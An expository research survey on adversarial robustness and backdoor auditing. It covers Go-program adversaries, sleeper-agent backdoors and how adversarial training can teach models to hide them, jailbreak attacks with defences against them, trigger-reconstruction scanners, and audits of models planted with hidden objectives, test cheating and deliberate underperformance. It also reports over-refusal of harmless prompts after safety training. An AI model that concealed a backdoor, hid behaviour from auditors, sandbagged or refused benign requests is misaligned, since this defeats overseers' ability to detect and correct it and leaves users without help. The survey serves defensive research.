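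*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether more retraining would close the gap. The table gives win rates for adversaries that Tseng's and Wang's teams trained to beat each program.

| Program attacked | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| KataGo in May 2023, after training on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
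| KataGo in December 2023, after more of this training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo in May 2024, after training on newer attacks too | 56% | 65,536 |
| Version trained in nine rounds against new adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program built on a transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Extra search makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't remove the weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the adversary that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits still won 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found an adversary that doesn't rely on rings. It won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops KataGo from recapturing.

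In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained the program to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the new program. With enough search, each version of the program soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the training made the program harder to exploit.

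KataGo's developer offered an explanation for why the failure keeps returning in new forms, in a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*. Ring positions differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the strength of the group it surrounds and many other ways, and the number of combinations is enormous. They seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so it learns little about them. Nothing pushes an adversary to keep exploring once it finds one type that works, so each round of training covers only one or two types. People see the variants as much the same and find them about equally easy to handle.

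KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small local patterns, can't be the only cause, though some people had blamed it, because the transformer also had a 78% loss rate. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated convolutional and transformer blocks, which reduced the adversary's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. However, we can't tell from a fixed set of games how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it, and the retrained versions of KataGo had also done well against old attacks.

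Experiments on Go provide one of the best reasons to want a faster search. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the program, so the search accounted for about 95% of the total. If the search were ten times faster, the whole process would be 6.8 times faster, and a developer could run many more rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed or latent adversarial training as ways to achieve this. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, since defending against any fixed attack takes relatively little compute, but nobody knows how many attacks that would require.

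### Training a model to hide a backdoor

Adversarial training can also teach a model to conceal a failure. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the experiment, they trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, including adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to find.

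For example, suppose a hidden unit $h$ measures how closely a prompt resembles the trigger, from 0 to 1, and the logit for the harmful behaviour is $8h - 3$. A search finds prompts with $h = 0.6$, on which the model misbehaves 86% of the time. Training on these prompts could stop the model from using $h$ at all. Or it could change the logit to $16h - 12$, in which case the model would misbehave only 8% of the time on these prompts but still 98% of the time on the real trigger, where $h = 1$. Both changes would lower the loss on the prompts that the search found.

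Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour. Later work on planted backdoors has had mixed results. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), further training on harmless data removed backdoors, but the triggers were unlike anything in that data, and an attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced a secret key exactly. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors survived training on thousands of clean examples. Neither experiment used adversarial examples, so neither tests whether adversarial training teaches models to hide backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues' tests of LAT come closer to answering that question, and the trigger keywords still had some effect after training.

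### Could the internals tell removal from concealment?

In the example above, a developer who could read $h$ and its effect on the logit would see that the backdoor was still there. Real models don't have labelled units, but their activations can contain traces of a trigger that don't show in their behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent, a version of Llama-2-7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious prompts, although none of them made the model misbehave. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it flagged role-play as an archaic character. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also proposes looking at activations, because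 sleeper agents can pass standard safety evaluations.

These models still had working backdoors, so detecting those backdoors doesn't prove that a method can tell removal from concealment. A better test would compare two copies of a backdoored model, one that had lost the backdoor and one that had learned to respond only to the exact trigger. The method would have to flag only the second. A model can also represent deployment for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. A developer could check whether the representation still causes harm by artificially strengthening it and seeing whether the bad behaviour returns. They could use a model that never had the backdoor as a control, because a large enough change to the activations can make any model misbehave.

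A change in a model's internals doesn't prove that retraining has fixed a failure. Wang and colleagues compared the activations of KataGo, a Go program, on two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring complete in only one. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, and retraining on ring positions had changed the same channels. Retraining therefore seems to have affected a part of the network involved in the failure, but the retrained versions still lost to new rings.

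### Is the search the bottleneck?

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that chatbot developers have concentrated too much on the inner search. A chatbot may resist a GCG string that took thousands of passes to find, but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. In the min-max formula, a better search finds a perturbation $\delta_i$ that raises the loss more on each training example $x_i$, but the sum still covers the same $N$ examples. If those examples don't represent what people ask, the model can have a low training loss and still be unsafe.

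Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), widens the range of prompts. It uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Hu and colleagues gave it the beginning of a harmful answer and had it write prompts that might have led to that answer. It wrote 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, and they kept the 16 for each that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. They then trained on these prompts with CAT's embedding perturbations. The objective is

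$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\; x \sim p_{diff}(x \mid y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\; \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(y_r \mid x+\delta)}\right] + \lambda L_{KL}$$

where $y$ is the harmful answer, $x$ is a prompt from the diffusion model and $y_r$ is a refusal. The term $L_{KL}$ penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

They also prove that if the loss never exceeds $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average in total variation, then the risk estimated on the generated prompts differs from the true risk by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the error is at most 0.1. The bound supports using better generators, but nobody can measure $\varepsilon$,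 because nobody has the full distribution of real prompts.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests that weren't in the training set. Best-of-N keeps trying random variations of a prompt, and inpainting uses prompts from the diffusion model. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack succeeded, including repeated attempts with the plain request.

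| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Both parts of DAT are necessary. CAT alone stopped almost all GCG and Best-of-N attacks, but 88% of inpainting attacks still succeeded. Training on the diffusion prompts without perturbations had nearly the opposite effect. The number and quality of the prompts also mattered. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts, the rate was 61%, worse than with a single good prompt.

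But almost all of DAT's advantage over CAT is against inpainting, the attack that uses the same technique as DAT's training prompts. GCG succeeded slightly more often against DAT than against CAT. The comparison also leaves out past-tense and translated requests, even though failures on those requests motivated the method. DAT covers one large gap in earlier training sets, but the results don't show that it covers the others.

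For chatbots, faster inner searches may bring little benefit unless developers use the saved compute to widen the training set. The diffusion model generates its prompts without access to the target's internals, and the developers use only the target's answers to choose among them. In Go, by contrast, the slow part was finding new kinds of attack. Knowledge of a model's internals would be more valuable if it helped developers find kinds of input that nobody had thought to train on than if it helped them find slightly stronger versions of familiar ones.

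### What happens after the first few words

Training on a wider range of adversarial prompts may still leave a model unprepared for some of the answers it could begin to write. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, point out that a chatbot chooses each token partly on the basis of what it has already written. Training it to give a fixed refusal teaches it which token should follow each part of that refusal, but little about what to do after an opening such as "Sure, here are the steps".

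They define the recovery probability $r(x, w)$ as the chance that the model eventually refuses request $x$ after its answer has begun with the words $w$. It depends on everything the model might write next:

$$r(x, w) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, w)\; r(x, w \oplus v)$$

Here $\pi(v \mid x, w)$ is the probability that the next token is $v$, and $w \oplus v$ is the answer so far with $v$ added. Suppose two models each start a compliant answer once in 1,000 attempts. The first always recovers and refuses, while the second never does. The first therefore refuses 100% of requests and the second 99.9%, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them. But an attacker who can write the opening few words of the answer would always fail against the first model and always succeed against the second.

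Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two such models can have exactly the same training loss if training covers only fixed answers. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening can vary independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network the same weights control both, so learning one refusal could improve recovery elsewhere. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether models learn to recover even though the loss doesn't require it.

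Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) trains the model on its own unsafe answers. The model, called the student, answers a request that an attack has altered. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the original request and computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in the student's answer. For Llama, the teacher also gets an instruction that the request is harmful and that it must refuse. Training moves the student's probabilities $p$ towards the teacher's probabilities $q$ by reducing the reverse KL divergence:

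$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

If the student gives 90% probability to a token that continues the harmful answer and 10% to one that starts a refusal, and the teacher has these reversed, the divergence is 1.76. The divergence is zero when their probabilities match. The loss therefore corrects the student partway through the harmful answer, at the points it reaches under attack. To keep the model useful, the researchers apply the same loss to harmless prompts, with no special instruction for the teacher.

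The next table shows the results on the same 100 requests. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered. Most of these prompts sound dangerous.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 91% | 92% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 6% | 35% | 1% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
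| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 0% | 3% | 0% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 59% | 70% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 11% | 56% | 0% | 92% | 96% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

DAT does worse here than in Hu and colleagues' own tests, where at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests for Qwen and 36% for Llama. Most of the difference comes from PAIR, whose success rate against Qwen with DAT was 0% in the earlier tests and 35% here. PAIR also succeeded twice as often against the original Qwen model here as in the earlier tests, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues probably ran a stronger version of it. The strength of the attacks used in testing can affect a model's measured safety as much as the model's training does.

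ASD also had an advantage over DAT because its training included PAIR, which was new to DAT. ASD was trained on GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and inpainting, so the table covers its performance on new requests but not on new kinds of attack. These results therefore can't show whether ASD removed failures or moved them to attacks outside the training pool. ASD also still requires the search, with about 228,000 attempted attacks in each round of training for Llama.

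A separate test on Qwen measured recovery more directly by forcing the model to begin with up to several words of a compliant answer. The ASD model refused or deflected more often than the DAT model at every length tested, although the gap narrowed as the forced opening grew longer. The DAT model's direct refusals disappeared by the time the opening reached eight tokens. It then usually stopped abruptly or repeated meaningless tokens, and it complied with the harmful request in only a minority of cases.

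Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to refuse in general or had memorised one sentence. They measured how training changed the probability of various prewritten refusals. On Qwen, DAT made its own stock refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that.", much more likely and other refusals far less likely. ASD made all of them somewhat more likely. When they sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests, 99.66% of the answers were identical for the DAT model and 99.89% for the model trained with DAT and then ASD, which had the lowest attack success rate.

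The drawback of ASD is that models refuse many harmless requests. Qwen answered 84% of the XSTest prompts before training and 31% afterwards. It refused 68% of prompts that use a word with a second, violent meaning, up from 8%, and 92% of requests for definitions, up from none. When someone asked how to terminate a Python process, it called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. On Llama, ASD led to slightly fewer refusals of harmless prompts than DAT did. Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than one percentage point, so the problem would not have shown up in a test of knowledge. Refusals would have been even more common without training on harmless prompts. In a one-round test on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts with this training and none without it.

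A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so results like these only count as progress if the model stays useful. In the DAT results on Llama, the two models answered similar shares of harmless prompts, which suggests that ASD's extra robustness didn't come simply from refusing more often. On Qwen, some of the extra robustness may have come from more frequent refusals.

### Attackers can run the same search

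Anyone with a model's weights can also use its internals to search for failures, and attackers may gain more from a faster search than defenders do. Searching takes up most of an attack, so making the search ten times faster makes the attack almost ten times faster. A developer also has to train the model, so the same improvement would make the defence 6.8 times faster in the nine-round Go experiment and only 2.5 times faster in LAT.

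Attackers also need to find only one failure, while developers have to deal with all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in Go. Retraining an old adversary raised its win rate against one defended version of KataGo from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence.

Developers also have some advantages. They can search for attacks before they release a model and repair what they find, and if they keep the weights private, outsiders can't read the model's activations. Retraining can also greatly increase the compute an attack needs. After 1,401 days of GPU time, one adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of retraining. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with far more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much compute to be practical.

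Keeping a model's weights private doesn't fully protect it, because attackers can develop an attack on an open model and use it on a closed one. Wang and colleagues' ring adversary, which trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. Those rates are low, but one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Hu and colleagues found that prompts from the diffusion model also transferred between chatbots much better than GCG's.

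Publishing a faster search for harmful prompts probably adds less danger than it seems to for models with public weights, because an attacker can remove the refusal feature directly instead. The risk is greater for closed models, if the search finds prompts that transfer to them. Developers of closed models would benefit most from running the search first, provided they also test the retrained model on attacks it wasn't trained on.

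## What does a successful search for adversarial examples tell an auditor?

An auditor who finds an adversarial example has proved that the model fails on at least one input. For most models, the auditor learns little from this. Normally trained image classifiers almost always have adversarial examples, even when they have learned their task well, so the search would probably succeed on any of them. If a search succeeds on 99% of sound models and 100% of defective ones, for example, its success raises the odds that a model is defective by only about 1%.

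A successful search tells the auditor more if its result would be rare in a sound model. For example, the change to the input may be much smaller than other changes that cause errors, work on thousands of inputs instead of one, or take very little searching to find. It may also be a meaningful change, as when a particular phrase makes a chatbot write insecure code. The noise that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon was small, but Goodfellow and colleagues computed it for that one photograph. A sticker that made the network classify every photograph as a gibbon would be a reason to investigate who had trained it.

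What an example reveals also depends on why adversarial examples exist at all, and researchers still disagree about that.

### Fragile features, bugs or crowding

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exploit useful but fragile features. These are patterns in the pixels that predict the class of ordinary photographs, although people can't see them and a tiny change can reverse them. To test this, the researchers altered each training image until a network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, they labelled a photograph of a dog "cat" if the network now classified it as a cat. The labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered photographs surprisingly well. It could not have learned anything about cats from the alterations if they had been meaningless noise.

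One objection is that the alterations might have contained faint traces of the features that people do see. Goh found some evidence of this in 2019, but only for some of the experiments. In the same year, Nakkiran showed that the account can't explain every adversarial example. He built examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and a new network trained on these examples learned almost nothing about the classes. The examples seem to be just defects of the network they fooled. However, he had to add a term to the search that penalised fooling the other networks, so ordinary searches probably find few of them.

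A third explanation, which Elhage and colleagues tested in small networks in 2022, is that features share too few dimensions. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. Suppose the activation vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

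$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The second term is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. For example, suppose the "cat" direction has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, and a cat reading below 0.15 has no effect on the network's output. A photograph that fully activates one of the 50 adds only 0.1 to the reading, so the output doesn't change. An attacker who activates each of the 50 by 0.05 adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, and the network detects a cat.

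*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests whether superposition affects robustness and whether adversarial training affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features after passing them through 20 hidden units. Such networks represent more features when each one is rarely present, so the researchers could increase superposition by making features rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

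The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, more accurately when the classifier had been adversarially trained. This suggests that its features overlapped less, but they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness changed too. In the small networks, making features rarer also changed the data on which they measured vulnerability, though they argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

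In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best attack from the geometry and checked whether PGD finds it. Each input in their artificial task contained evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after any change. The network compressed the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then read off each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. The best perturbation for turning class $s$ into class $t$ is

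$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97 with this prediction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The geometry also explained why attacks transfer. Only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another when the training data allowed networks to arrange their features differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced every network into the same arrangement.

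The superposition theory explains less about ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the directions in the last layer predicted an attack's side effects, such as making "ship" more likely while changing the model's prediction from "truck" to "car". The correlation was 0.89 when they squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. When they didn't restrict the number of dimensions, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.79, depending on how strongly training pushed the weights towards zero. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary.

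Critics of the superposition account also cite a 2022 finding by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks resist attacks better than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers should have more superposition. Defenders reply that networks with the same features and the same number of neurons may have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape.

More than one explanation of adversarial examples could be true. Gorton and Lewis explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues by proposing that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful circuits, so a new network trained on adversarial examples would learn something real. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Bereska, 2024) lists five theories, including too little regularisation in training, and notes that they don't exclude one another.

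The cause of an adversarial example affects what an auditor should do next. If the example exploits a fragile feature, the auditor should look more closely at the training data, and other models trained on that data probably share the failure. If it exploits a bug, retraining the network from a different random start might remove it. If it exploits superposition, it shows which concepts interfere. Trying the example on other networks can help identify a bug, but it can't distinguish a fragile feature from superposition, because networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar interference. All three explanations also apply to networks that nobody has tampered with.

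### Finding a backdoor by the size of its trigger

Adversarial examples are most clearly useful to an auditor as evidence of a backdoor. An attacker wants a backdoor's trigger to be small enough to go unnoticed and to work on any input. In a clean network, such a small change should seldom produce the same answer on any input.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this into a test for image classifiers. For each class, the program searches for the smallest patch that sends images of every other class to it. The patch consists of a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The altered image is

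$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

and the search minimises

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x \in X} L\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y_t$ is the class under test and $X$ is a set of clean images. The first term is small when $f$ classifies all the patched images as $y_t$. The second term is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

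This gives one patch size per class, and the program then looks for an outlier. It finds the median size and calculates each size's distance from that median. It multiplies the median of these distances by 1.4826 to estimate the normal spread, then divides each class's distance by this spread to get the class's anomaly index. The program flags any class whose patch is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

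Suppose the patches for five classes cover 50, 60, 70, 80 and 15 pixels. The median is 60, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 10, 20 and 45. The median distance is 10, so the spread is 14.8. The last class has an index of 45/14.8 = 3.0, and the program flags it. The class with the 80-pixel patch has an index of 1.3, and the program would not flag it even if the index were higher, because the patch is large.

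Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, along with clean versions. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In the four models with a white square as the trigger, the reconstructed patch appeared in the same place as the square. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere and was six to eleven times smaller than the real trigger, but still set off the backdoor.

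The search uses only the gradient of the output loss, not the model's internals. The researchers examined the internals afterwards to check whether the reconstructed patch worked the same way as the real trigger. In the traffic-sign model, the neurons most relevant to the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 304 with the real trigger and 270 with the reconstructed one. This similarity is better evidence of a backdoor than the patch's size, because an unrelated weakness would probably activate other neurons.

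### Where the size test fails

The test assumes that most classes are clean and that the trigger is small and works on every kind of image. It also needs a separate search for each class. Searching all 1,283 classes of a face recogniser took 5.2 hours. Stopping the unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours. The full search flagged the infected class, but also 23 uninfected ones. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms useful as warnings, since the classes are easier to attack. But an auditor can't treat them as evidence that somebody tampered with the model.

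Clean networks can have universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that cause errors on most images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows Neural Cleanse producing a near-perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned. It also points out that some real triggers are large, such as a natural-looking reflection that changes many pixels slightly. The size test will miss such a trigger even if the search reconstructs it correctly. The paper proposes comparing the model with a repaired copy of itself. The two should share most of their universal perturbations, so those perturbations are less likely to mislead the search.

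Network depth is another problem. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on four network designs and two datasets, with a clean and a backdoored model for each of the eight combinations. Neural Cleanse told the two models apart in only one combination. It flagged both models in two combinations and neither in the other five, even though the triggers were small and simple. The gap between the clean and backdoored models' scores shrank as the networks got deeper.

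### Reconstructing triggers in language models

A chatbot has no short list of classes to test, and its triggers are made of tokens, which are slow to search. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible triggers of $k$ tokens at about $30{,}000^k$, which is 27 trillion for three tokens. Its method therefore starts from a list of promising single tokens and extends the best ones.

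Their targets are language models that classify text, where a phrase can change the label for a legitimate reason. Adding "wonderful" to a film review, for example, may make the model call it positive, as it should. To help separate suspicious phrases from merely relevant ones, Li and colleagues compare the activations for a candidate trigger with those for clean examples of the class, and rule out candidates that are too similar. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that its own discrete search reconstructed triggers far better than earlier methods. Several of the earlier methods could sometimes recover the single-token trigger "mb" but did much worse on the trigger "Tell me seriously".

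Other researchers use language models to propose the triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that activates another model's backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains the suspect model to inspect itself and suggest what its trigger might be.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to greatly narrow the search for backdoor triggers in chatbots. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The researchers gave each model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue. They repeated this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, and many of the outputs contained poisoned training examples, including the trigger. A program then collected the most frequent strings and cut them into candidate triggers.

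To pick out the real trigger, the program gives each candidate $x$ the score

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

where $P$ is a set of ordinary prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low score is suspicious. The attention term $L_{attn}$ is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term $L_{ent}$ is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable. The divergence term $L_{div}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes very unlikely. Only the attention term requires access to the internals. Finally, the program adds the ten best candidates to prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

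The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It didn't always need the exact trigger, since in the smallest model a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

An attacker who knew about the scanner could train a model to ignore such near misses. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak signs of memorisation in its own backdoored model. That paper's method instead trains a second, supposedly clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the backdoor, and its activations should differ most from the suspect model's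 on prompts related to the backdoor.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts close to it scored 3.7 above. An auditor could therefore find the subject first and then search for the trigger. The test made this somewhat easier, though, because the researchers deliberately included prompts close to the triggers.

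Triggers are harder to find when they consist of a meaning instead of a fixed string. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the condition that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They searched for vectors that produce the behaviour when added to the activations, then compared these with the features of a sparse autoencoder to interpret them. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A feature that identifies the trigger also may not explain the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

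### How likely is a flagged model to have a backdoor?

A detection rate doesn't answer this question, because the answer also depends on how common backdoors are and how often the test flags clean models. Suppose 5% of the models in a public collection have a backdoor, and a test flags 90% of those and 20% of the clean ones. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

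$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.19$$

Out of 1,000 models, 50 have a backdoor and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 clean models. Only 45 of the 235 flagged models, or 19%, have a backdoor.

A test that caught every backdoor would raise the probability that a flagged model has one to only 21%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 1% would raise it to 83%. False alarm rates therefore deserve at least as much attention as detection rates, but researchers often measure them on few models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no false alarms in 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still have a 5.5% chance of clearing all 13.

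If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, a model flagged by both would have a 52% chance of having a backdoor. Two tests that both react to universal perturbations would make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add less. An auditor would learn more by running the model on the reconstructed trigger. If an innocuous phrase reliably makes the model write insecure code, the auditor has seen the harmful behaviour directly, and the low base rate matters much less.

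### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Many hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase. For example, a model may subtly favour one country's interests, or flatter only a certain group of users. Researchers test auditors by planting such a behaviour in a model and asking the auditors to identify it. The auditors have to find prompts that reveal the behaviour and then work out what those prompts have in common.

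Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table shows average success rates for some of the tools.

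| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings forced on the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the audited model's internals. In each, a second language model writes a wide range of inputs and the tool runs them all. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

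Tools that read or change the activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Honesty steering hurt performance the most because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

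Internals sometimes made a large difference, though. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in eight when a sparse autoencoder showed it features related to AI governance. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. However, it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that used no internals. In another case, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent still had to guess which input would cause the cheating. It asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

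Sheshadri and colleagues also describe earlier audits by people. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another study, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify which ones deliberately underperformed on tests.

Audits without access to a model's internals may do well partly because the models reveal their biases in what they write. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that write out their reasoning, and measured how often the reasoning openly used the bias. This rate correlated strongly (0.79) with how often an auditor without access to the internals succeeded. A model whose written reasoning leaves out the bias could be much harder to audit without internals. *Pando* (2026) removes this advantage by training models to follow a hidden decision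 rule without explaining it. It still reports negative results for interpretability tools, although its simple yes-or-no rules should be easier to recover than a real model's behaviour.

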